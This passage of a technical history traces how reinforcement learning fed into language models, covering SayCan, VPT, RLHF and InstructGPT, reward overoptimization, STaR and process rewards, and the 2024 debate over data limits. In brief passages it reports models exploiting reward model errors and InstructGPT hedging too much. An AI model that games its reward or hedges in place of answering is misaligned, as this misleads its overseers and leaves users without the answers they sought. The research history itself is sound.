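Google had taken a more direct route to the same kind of knowledge a month before Gato. A language model can describe how to clean up a spill because people have written about it, but it has no information about what is in the room or what the robot can do. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model suggesting a vacuum cleaner to a robot that doesn't have one. Alex Irpan, who in 2018 had wanted a reasonable prior for real-world tasks, was on the team. Its system, SayCan, combines a language model's estimate of how likely each of the robot's skills is to be the right next step with a second network's estimate of whether the robot could carry out that skill now.

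SayCan used a fixed list of short skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". It gave a language model the instruction and read off the probability the model assigned to each description as the next step, rather than asking it to write a plan freely. This restricted the choice to skills the robot already had.

The estimate of whether a skill will work comes from reinforcement learning. In a simulator, the team trained a value function, which predicts future reward, giving 1 if the robot completed the skill and 0 if it did not. With that reward, the value of a state is an estimate of the chance of success. SayCan picks the skill with the highest product:

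$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$$

Here i is the instruction, ℓ_π is the description of skill π, s is the current state, and c_π is the event that the robot completes the skill. The second factor is the language model's score, which the formula uses as the probability that the skill makes progress if it succeeds. A skill that fails is assumed to make none. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, adds its description to the text, and repeats until "done" scores highest.

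Suppose somebody says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and the sponge is out of sight. In this example, the language-model scores, the raw values and the 0.95 for finding a sponge are invented, but the constants used to convert the raw values come from the SayCan paper. For picking things up, a raw value of 0.2 counts as impossible and 0.5 as certain, and "done" always gets 0.1.

| Skill | Language model's score | Raw value | Chance the robot succeeds | Product |
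|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.23 | (0.23 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | – | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Pick up the coke can | 0.10 | 0.47 | (0.47 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Done | 0.05 | – | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model alone would select picking up a sponge that the robot can't see, and the value function alone would favour finding a sponge or picking up the can, whatever the instruction. Multiplying their scores selects "find a sponge". When the robot reaches the sponge, the raw value for picking it up might rise to 0.44, which converts to 0.8. If the language model now also scores that skill 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the robot picks up the sponge.

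Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. A plan or an attempt counted as a success if at least two of three human judges agreed that it was. In the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a valid plan for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74% of them. In a real office kitchen, the figures fell to 81% and 60%.

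Without the value function, the language model planned correctly 67% of the time, or 74% if it wrote the plan freely and a program matched each step to the nearest skill. These totals show a smaller gain from the value functions than the near doubling stated in the paper's introduction. The gain was largest on instructions that depended on the current state of the kitchen and robot, where plans succeeded 64% of the time with the value function, 18% without it, and 36% with freely written plans. The language model mattered far more. The robot completed none of the instructions when the team fed them straight to its policy, and 9% when the team matched each one to the most similar known command.

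The team then replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller Google model, and left the robot unchanged. Valid plans fell from 84% to 70% and completed tasks from 74% to 61%. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that a better language model can improve a robot without new robot data.

SayCan could use only the skills on its list, and teaching them took a lot of work. To teach the robot's arm, people wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 68,000 demonstrations with 10 robots over 11 months. Another 276,000 attempts by the robots themselves added only 12,000 successes. Some skills were still unreliable. SayCan planned all 21 requests involving a drawer correctly but completed a third of them. It also had little ability to detect when a skill had failed, and it had trouble with words such as "not". The team found that it could handle a request for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine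 if the language model first wrote a sentence of explanation, but they showed only a few successful examples.

The system used reinforcement learning to estimate which actions were possible. The language model, which chose what to do, was pretrained and fine-tuned on text and did not learn from the robot's successes or failures in any of these experiments.

### Learning to play Minecraft from videos

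Many computer tasks have plenty of recorded video but no record of the actions people took. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used such video to teach a network to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. They had wider uses in mind, and listed browsing websites and booking flights among the tasks that are very hard to learn by reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI had wanted Universe to cover such tasks in 2016.

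A video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. The team filled this gap in stages:

1. Contractors played Minecraft for $20 an hour while a program recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements.
2. A network called an inverse-dynamics model learned to work out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next. If a block breaks in the following frames, the player must have been attacking it, and the model doesn't need to know why.
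3. The team collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and filtered out segments with other game modes, logos or a picture of the player. About 70,000 hours remained.
4. The inverse-dynamics model labelled these videos with its best guess at each action.
5. A second network, with half a billion parameters, learned to predict each action from the frames up to that point. Training it took about nine days on 720 GPUs.

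The last step is behaviour cloning, and its loss has the same form as the one for language models:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

The o terms are video frames, and a is the action at time t. The inverse-dynamics model on the right uses the whole clip up to frame T, while the policy π uses only the past, as a player would.

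The best inverse-dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of contractor play and identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. About 100 hours, costing roughly $2,000, would have been nearly as useful for labelling the 70,000 hours of unlabelled video. Models learned to make crafting tables only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of that video, and stone tools only with the full 70,000 hours and further fine-tuning. The team used a smaller model in every test below 70,000 hours, so the larger network may explain part of that last gain.

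The pretrained model could chop down trees, swim, hunt animals and occasionally build a crafting table, which takes a skilled person about 970 consecutive actions. But it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It had learned to play Minecraft the way people on the internet play it, which includes a lot of wandering. Fine-tuning on recordings of contractors building a house raised its crafting-table rate 213-fold, and the model made its first wooden and stone tools.

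The team then used reinforcement learning on a much harder goal, crafting a diamond pickaxe within 10 minutes of starting in a new world. Skilled players usually need more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The agent used the same keyboard and mouse controls as a person, at 20 actions a second, and earned a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe, with larger rewards for later items. Chopping one log takes 60 attack actions in a row while facing a tree. A random policy that attacks half the time would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, which is close to the odds in the 20-step example at the start.

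| Training before reinforcement learning | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None (random parameters) | Almost no reward; never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Video pretraining | Learned everything up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, but could not smelt iron |
| Video pretraining, then cloning of videos of the first minutes of play | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of attempts, diamonds in almost 20%, a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

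Human players given the same goal and the same 10 minutes made an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent was at human level for iron pickaxes and diamonds, but well below it for diamond pickaxes. Earlier systems, which had 15 minutes and simplified controls, found diamonds in about 0.1% of attempts. Baker and colleagues believed their agent was the first to craft a diamond pickaxe.

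The second row suggests that a pretrained model must sometimes succeed at a task before reinforcement learning can improve it. The team suspected that the model almost never smelted iron, even with everything it needed, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to reinforce. Additional behavioral cloning on early-game videos made the first steps reliable enough for the agent to reach the later ones and learn from them.

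Reinforcement learning can also erase skills the agent learned in pretraining. At first, the agent earns rewards only for logs and planks, and updates that make it better at getting them can overwrite skills it has not yet had a chance to use, such as operating a furnace. Baker and colleagues penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved too far from those of the pretrained policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 attempts, with the agent still making basic wooden items.

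The whole run took about 1.3 million attempts, or at most 25 years of play, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that pretraining on video removed much of the need for exploration. The team tested only one game and rewarded every intermediate item, which few real tasks allow. The run from random parameters failed within this training budget and with these controls, but a much longer run might have learned something.

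### Where the prior came from in each system

| System | Source of the prior | Does reinforcement learning follow? | What reinforcement learning contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Recorded play, mostly by earlier agents | No, though a 2022 extension added it | The recorded play |
| Gato | Play by specialist agents, plus text and images | No | The specialists that produced most of the data |
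| SayCan | A language model's training text; human demonstrations for the robot's skills | Not for the language model | An estimate of whether a skill will work, which raised valid plans from 67% to 84% |
| VPT | 70,000 hours of people playing Minecraft, with inferred actions | Yes | Progress from rarely building a crafting table to a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of attempts |

Of the four, only VPT used reinforcement learning to improve the pretrained policy itself, and only VPT clearly went beyond what its pretraining could do. Gato's designers thought the model could in principle be trained with reinforcement learning too, but for simplicity they used only imitation. They also suggested video as a way around their shortage of data, citing VPT.

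VPT went through the stages that labs later used for reasoning models, in the same order. It was pretrained on a very large body of human behaviour, then fine-tuned with supervised learning on a smaller, better-chosen set. Reinforcement learning came last, with a reward that a program could compute from the items the agent had obtained. DeepSeek's R1-Zero later skipped the middle stage. AlphaGo had followed a similar order, but it learned from records of expert moves that included the actions. VPT showed that the prior could come from noisy internet material. It also included a reinforcement-learning run from random parameters, and the comparison strongly supports Yao's later argument that the early agents lacked the right prior.

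VPT's main limitation was that it could not take instructions in language. The network received only past frames as input, so users could not ask it to build a house or find a village. Baker and colleagues tried adding the videos' captions, but this made the agent only weakly steerable. Each new goal therefore needed its own reward and reinforcement learning run. A language model can take a goal in its prompt. It also needs no inverse-dynamics model to recover people's actions, because its training text already records them in words.

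## Reinforcement learning in a small role inside language models, 2017–2023

VPT's team had to define a reward for each new goal, but no program can reliably score most of what people want from a language model, such as a clear explanation or a tactful email. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had been working on this problem since 2017, when both labs were still training agents on games. They developed a method that learns the reward from people's choices, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF kept reinforcement learning in use as a short last stage of training after the labs turned to pretraining.

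### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. People chose the clip they preferred. A neural network, now usually known as a reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the agent trained on its predictions without seeing the game's score. The reward model gives each clip a score r, and the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

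$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The gap between two responses' reward model scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other, much as the gap between two Elo ratings predicts the result of a chess game. If response A scores 1 point more than response B, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 points raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

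Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the team needed them to judge less than 1% of the agent's experience. With about an hour of feedback, the method taught an agent to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise. The team kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, and found that this stopped it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

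### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 continued text but often ignored what the user had asked for. The team trained InstructGPT from it in three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the responses, using about 13,000 prompts.
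2. **Comparisons.** Contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts to give the better response in each pair the higher score.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, updated the model. Each rollout was a single response with a single reward. This step used 31,000 prompts and needed no new human labels.

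In the third step, the training algorithm maximised the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π_SFT is the fine-tuned model from the first step and π_RL is the model in training. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become 1,000 times as probable as it was before training, the logarithm is 6.9, so with a β of 0.1 the response loses 0.69 points. To offset that loss, its score from the reward model must be at least 0.69 points higher than those of the alternatives.

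OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a well-chosen prompt with examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3. People who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the model had learned more than the tastes of 40 contractors. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

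These results measure how well the model follows instructions more than what it can do. Plain RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 on some academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of the gain over GPT-3, though the contractors preferred the RLHF model to the fine-tuned one.

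OpenAI reported the compute for each stage of training InstructGPT, which labs seldom do. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, and about a thirteenth as much as OpenAI's Dota agent. These figures leave out the contractors' work. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building a larger model. Lambert's *Lecture 5* makes RLHF the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, and InstructGPT's compute proportions fit.

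### Why labs could not simply train for longer

Although 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning helped a lot, 600 would not necessarily help more, because the reward model is only a learned approximation of human judgement. InstructGPT's reward model predicted its own labellers' choices about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two labellers agreed with each other. It is a good guide to ordinary responses, but training searches for whatever scores highest, including responses the reward model overrates.

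Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked what the large one made of the results. Its score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the large model's score well:

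$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. This divergence is the average of the log-ratio in InstructGPT's penalty. The constants α and β are fitted, and this β is unrelated to the one in the penalty. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If the formula holds that far, the score falls back to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance, which erases all the gain from training.

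Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. The drift penalty did not raise the peak and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also used one model's judgement in place of people's, so the experiment shows the general pattern more reliably than its size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 with a method that trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

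InstructGPT had a mild tendency to hedge too much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility, a preference the reward model then learned.

### WebGPT: browsing with a language prior

Universe's web agents had started by clicking at random, whereas *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) started with GPT-3. The model received a text description of a web page and responded with commands such as search, click a link or quote a passage. To teach GPT-3 the command format, the OpenAI team first fine-tuned it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser to answer questions. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between answers and trained a reward model on most of them.

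Nakano and colleagues tried two ways of using the reward model. One was reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, as in InstructGPT. The other was rejection sampling, in which the model writes 64 answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. People preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to those of a model trained only to copy demonstrations 58% of the time, and they preferred the rejection sampling answers to that model's 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little, so the team left reinforcement learning out of its main models. People preferred the best main model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time.

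Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the other two methods, so reinforcement learning may have exploited its errors more easily. Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied, so rejection sampling had fewer distinct answers to choose from. But rejection sampling needs many attempts at every question, and reinforcement learning still helped when the computing budget per question was small.

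### STaR: learning from one's own correct answers

WebGPT and InstructGPT both relied on a learned reward. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used questions with known answers instead, so a program could check the result. Their "Self-Taught Reasoner" repeats a simple loop:

1. Prompt a language model with a few examples of worked reasoning, and have it write out reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions.
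2. Keep only the attempts that reach the right answer.
3. For the failed questions, give the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Keep the successful attempts but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then start again with the improved model.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that, without the third step, this method approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They tested it with GPT-J, an openly available 6-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice common-sense questions and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

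| Training of GPT-J | Common-sense questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, answers directly | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| None, prompted to reason first | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR's common-sense score nearly matched the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was about 30 times larger. On maths, STaR almost doubled the score of ordinary fine-tuning but still got about nine problems in ten wrong. The method also works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition.

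Because STaR checks only the final answer, it can train on bad reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer. With five options, a guess is right 20% of the time.

### Let's Verify Step by Step: checking the reasoning

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) dealt with this problem by checking every step. The OpenAI team, which included Ilya Sutskever, had people label each step in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems as correct, incorrect or unclear, producing about 800,000 labels. A process reward model learned to predict these labels. It scored a solution by the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for each step. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, but lowering one of them to 10% reduces the score to 8%.

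The team compared the process reward model with an outcome reward model, which was trained only on whether the final answer was correct. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. The process model's picks were correct on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult test, and it did better than the outcome model at every number of solutions tried. On recent exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. The two had been trained on different data, but the process model also did better in a smaller experiment that trained both on the same solutions, with labels from a large model instead of people.

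An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between feedback on steps and feedback on final answers in school maths, so the advantage of step feedback may depend on harder problems or more labels. Step feedback is also expensive, because people had to check the steps, while a program can check an answer. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a process reward model's scores can still exploit the reward model's errors without reasoning any better.

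Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning, but called this "a natural next step".

### Signs of a change of plan in 2023

In June 2023, Demis Hassabis told Wired that Gemini, the language model Google DeepMind was building, would draw on AlphaGo's methods. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* quotes him describing it as a mix of "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" and the language skills of large models. He was describing plans for an unreleased product while Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) wrote that its latest Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero to reason, but this is not evidence of how the company trained the first Gemini.

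The best-known sign from OpenAI is a Reuters report from November 2023, published days after the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, whom it soon reinstated. Unnamed sources told Reuters that staff researchers had written to the board about a possible breakthrough. They said that a project known as Q* could solve some maths problems at the level of schoolchildren, which had made researchers optimistic. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims. Q* is also the symbol for the ideal action values that DQN estimates, which prompted speculation that the project used reinforcement learning, but the name is weak evidence of its method. The paper by Lightman and colleagues, published six months earlier, is better evidence of OpenAI's direction because it openly stated the next step.

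### Why it took until 2024

By March 2022, STaR had combined a pretrained model, written reasoning and a reward that a program could check. Labs did not release models trained this way at large scale until OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

Weak base models probably explain much of the gap. GPT-2 could not start STaR's loop, and GPT-J could but stayed poor at maths. In his lecture, Lambert cites several sources suggesting that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with models from about 2024. In an earlier talk, Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance*, he asked why researchers "sleep on" the approach when it was becoming obvious that it worked on old models. The two views are compatible if "old" means a year or two, but then the strength of base models can't explain the whole delay. OpenAI already had GPT-4 when Lightman and colleagues did their work, and it could solve most of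 their problems given many attempts.

A shortage of checkable tasks is a less convincing explanation for reinforcement learning's small role. GSM8K had about 7,500 training problems, and its answers, like those in MATH, were easy to check automatically. But labs had little commercial reason to favour such tasks. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's data, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

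Neglect of reinforcement learning is harder to measure, but early results gave labs a reason for it. WebGPT's team had found that reinforcement learning added little to picking the best of 64 answers, and Gao and colleagues had shown that too much of it did harm. Both results came from learned rewards and revealed little about rewards based on checkable answers, but labs could easily have blamed reinforcement learning itself. In February 2024, the Chinese lab DeepSeek was still using a reward model to score attempts at maths problems, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Lambert adds that the software for this kind of training had since become more stable.

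The best-supported explanation for reinforcement learning's small role up to 2022 is that the models were too weak, because researchers tested them and they failed. After GPT-4, neglect is more plausible, but the delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 eighteen months later. If the reports about Q* are right, the company spent much of that time working on the problem.

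## The 2024 argument that pretraining was running out of data and returns

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1, three news organisations reported that the largest new language models were improving less than the labs had hoped. In the debate that followed, commentators often merged the claim that labs would soon run out of human text to train on with the claim that extra pretraining compute produced less improvement than it used to. Either can be true without the other, since a lab with unlimited text might still find a bigger model not worth its cost.

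### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, made the best-known estimate of when the text would run out, and revised it in 2024. They compared a slowly growing stock of text with fast-growing use. Their estimate of the stock in year y is a simple product:

$$S(y) = N \times B \times T \times (1+g)^{\,y-y_0}$$

N is the number of web pages that search engines index, about 250 billion judging by Google's index. B is the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, and T is tokens per byte, about 0.25. The growth rate g is between 0% and 10% a year, counted from the base year y₀. Multiplying the central values of N, B and T gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published median is higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from simulations that drew each quantity from a range.

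| Source | Estimated tokens (trillions) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including pages search engines can't reach | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | – |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | – |

The study adjusts the raw stock for quality and repetition. Much web text is junk, and earlier filtering experiments suggested that a lab can use only 10–40% of it without hurting the model. A model can also learn from the same text more than once, but each repetition helps less, so the team assumed that repetition could increase a dataset's effective size at most fivefold. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a web summary of the study, gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

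For use, Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models and found that training datasets had grown about 2.4 times a year. The largest in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, a dataset would reach about 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. The team also made a second projection from computing budgets. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, compute C is about 6 × (D/20) × D for a dataset of D tokens, so

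$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6}\,C}$$

The team averaged the two projections and put the median year for running out of data at 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. If labs cut running costs by training smaller models on more text, at five times the usual tokens per parameter, the data would run out about a year earlier.

If use grows 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock of text makes it last only nine or ten months longer. The forecast depends much more on whether that growth continues. The growth trend was partly guesswork for the most important models, because OpenAI and Google do not disclose their datasets. Villalobos and colleagues estimated about 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra by working backwards from estimates of their compute.

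### Sutskever's "peak data" talk

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded a new lab, Safe Superintelligence. On December 13 he spoke at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver while accepting an award for a paper he had written with two Google researchers ten years earlier (Dastin, 2024). "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said. According to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, his reason was that computing power keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data".

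The talk contained a forecast and an analogy but no new measurements. Taken literally, it also went further than the estimates by Villalobos and colleagues. If labs can use 10–40% of the indexed web, they have about 50 to 200 trillion good tokens without repeating data, several times what the largest known models had used. Sutskever thought existing data could take AI further, according to The Verge's *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*.

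The two views are closer to agreeing if "data" means text that is easy to get. The same filter applied to Common Crawl, which anyone can download, leaves about 13 to 52 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute would need about 3.2 times its text, or roughly 41 trillion tokens. It could therefore use up most of the good text in Common Crawl, while much of the wider web remained unused but harder to collect. This estimate is rough and its inputs are uncertain, but it fits what journalists were hearing at the time, that labs had used up the easily accessible data.

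Sutskever also had a commercial interest in the idea. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in The Obsolete Newsletter that Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its rivals, so it would benefit if spending more on pretraining no longer decided the race. But Sutskever had expected a change before the company existed. In Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recorded while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he said that scaling would account for a smaller share of progress than before, because large training runs now needed more time and infrastructure. He did not mention a shortage of text in that summary.

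### Images, synthetic text and private messages

The usual reply to the data argument is that labs can train on something else, but Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video could not prevent a bottleneck. They estimated that these together come to about 1,650 trillion tokens, more than the whole indexed web. Even if every one of those tokens were as useful as good text, they would postpone exhaustion by only about two to four years at the 2.4-fold growth rate, depending on how much usable text there is. Private messages and social media posts would add about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is hardly practical, since ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

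Synthetic data, which models write themselves, is the most plentiful substitute for human text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024. But models that train repeatedly on model output can lose the variety of human writing, although mixing in human text reduces the damage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI had trained Orion, its planned successor to GPT-4, partly on text from GPT-4 and o1, and one employee warned that the new model might come to resemble the older ones.

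Villalobos and colleagues found synthetic data most promising where a program can check it, as in mathematics, programming and games, citing AlphaZero's self-play as an example. They were unsure whether it would work for ordinary language, which is hard to check. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also requires outputs that a program can check, and it trains a model on its own attempts instead of new human text.

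### The November 2024 reports

The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* (2024) came first. According to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, Sam Altman told staff in May that he expected Orion, a new model, to be significantly better than OpenAI's last flagship model. Employees who had used or tested Orion said the gain was far smaller than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It was better at language tasks but perhaps not at coding, and it might cost more to run.

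Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, reported for Reuters that researchers at major labs had met delays and disappointing results in trying to beat GPT-4. Sutskever told them that results from scaling up pretraining had "plateaued". Bloomberg then reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic, in an article NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*.

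| Model | What sources said | Who said it | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Orion | Missed the performance OpenAI wanted; weak on unfamiliar coding questions | OpenAI employees (The Information); two people (NDTV) | Declined to comment |
| Google's next Gemini | Below internal expectations | Three people (NDTV) | "Pleased with the progress" |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | Better than the older Opus, but by less than its size and cost justified | One person (NDTV) | Declined to comment |

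The sources were anonymous and no outlet published test scores, but the sources had direct knowledge of the models, and separate teams of reporters heard similar things about Orion. Altman responded by posting "There is no wall" on X. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, said that Anthropic saw no evidence of levelling off, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. He called scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on without being certain. Neither man disputed a specific claim about a model, and both ran companies that depended on investors' confidence in further progress. Platformer noted that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars that month.

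The most repeated detail about OpenAI's Orion, that it matched GPT-4 early in training, was weaker evidence that scaling had stalled than it seemed. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) reported that the model reached that level after 20% of its training, while another account said a quarter. The remaining 80% of a training run multiplies the total compute used by five. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so this increase would lower the loss by only about 8%. A lab following the scaling law exactly would therefore see most of the improvement early.

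The comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was also uneven. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), whereas Orion used about 10 times as much as GPT-4. The formula predicts that loss falls by 21% with the larger increase and 11% with the smaller one, so employees should have expected a smaller improvement even if nothing had gone wrong. Loss does not translate neatly into usefulness, though, and Altman had evidently expected more.

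Labs had accepted since 2020 that, under a power law, each added unit of compute gives a smaller gain than the last, but each step had become more expensive. Bloomberg cited Amodei's estimate that a leading model cost $100 million to train in 2024 and that the figure would reach $100 billion within years. If chip prices stayed the same, that thousandfold increase would cut the loss by about 29%. A tenfold step was an easy decision when it cost a few million dollars, but by 2024 it could mean a billion-dollar model, which a lab would choose only if it had no better use for the money.

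An OpenAI employee quoted by Marketing AI Institute made roughly this point, writing that scaling up pretraining was "absolutely still a thing" and that there were now two dimensions to scale, training and the compute a model uses to answer. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, reposted a similar comment from Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic. Clark thought talk of a wall was true only in the narrow sense that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks.

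### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which let outsiders test it. Its high price was a clear sign of its size. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model since 2024.

According to OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 correctly answered about 71% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 54% for GPT-4o. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, GPT-4.5 scored 37% and GPT-4o scored 9%. These are large gains, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 80% and 87% on the same two tests. GPT-4.5 did better than o3-mini in areas such as knowledge of other languages, where a long chain of thought helps less.

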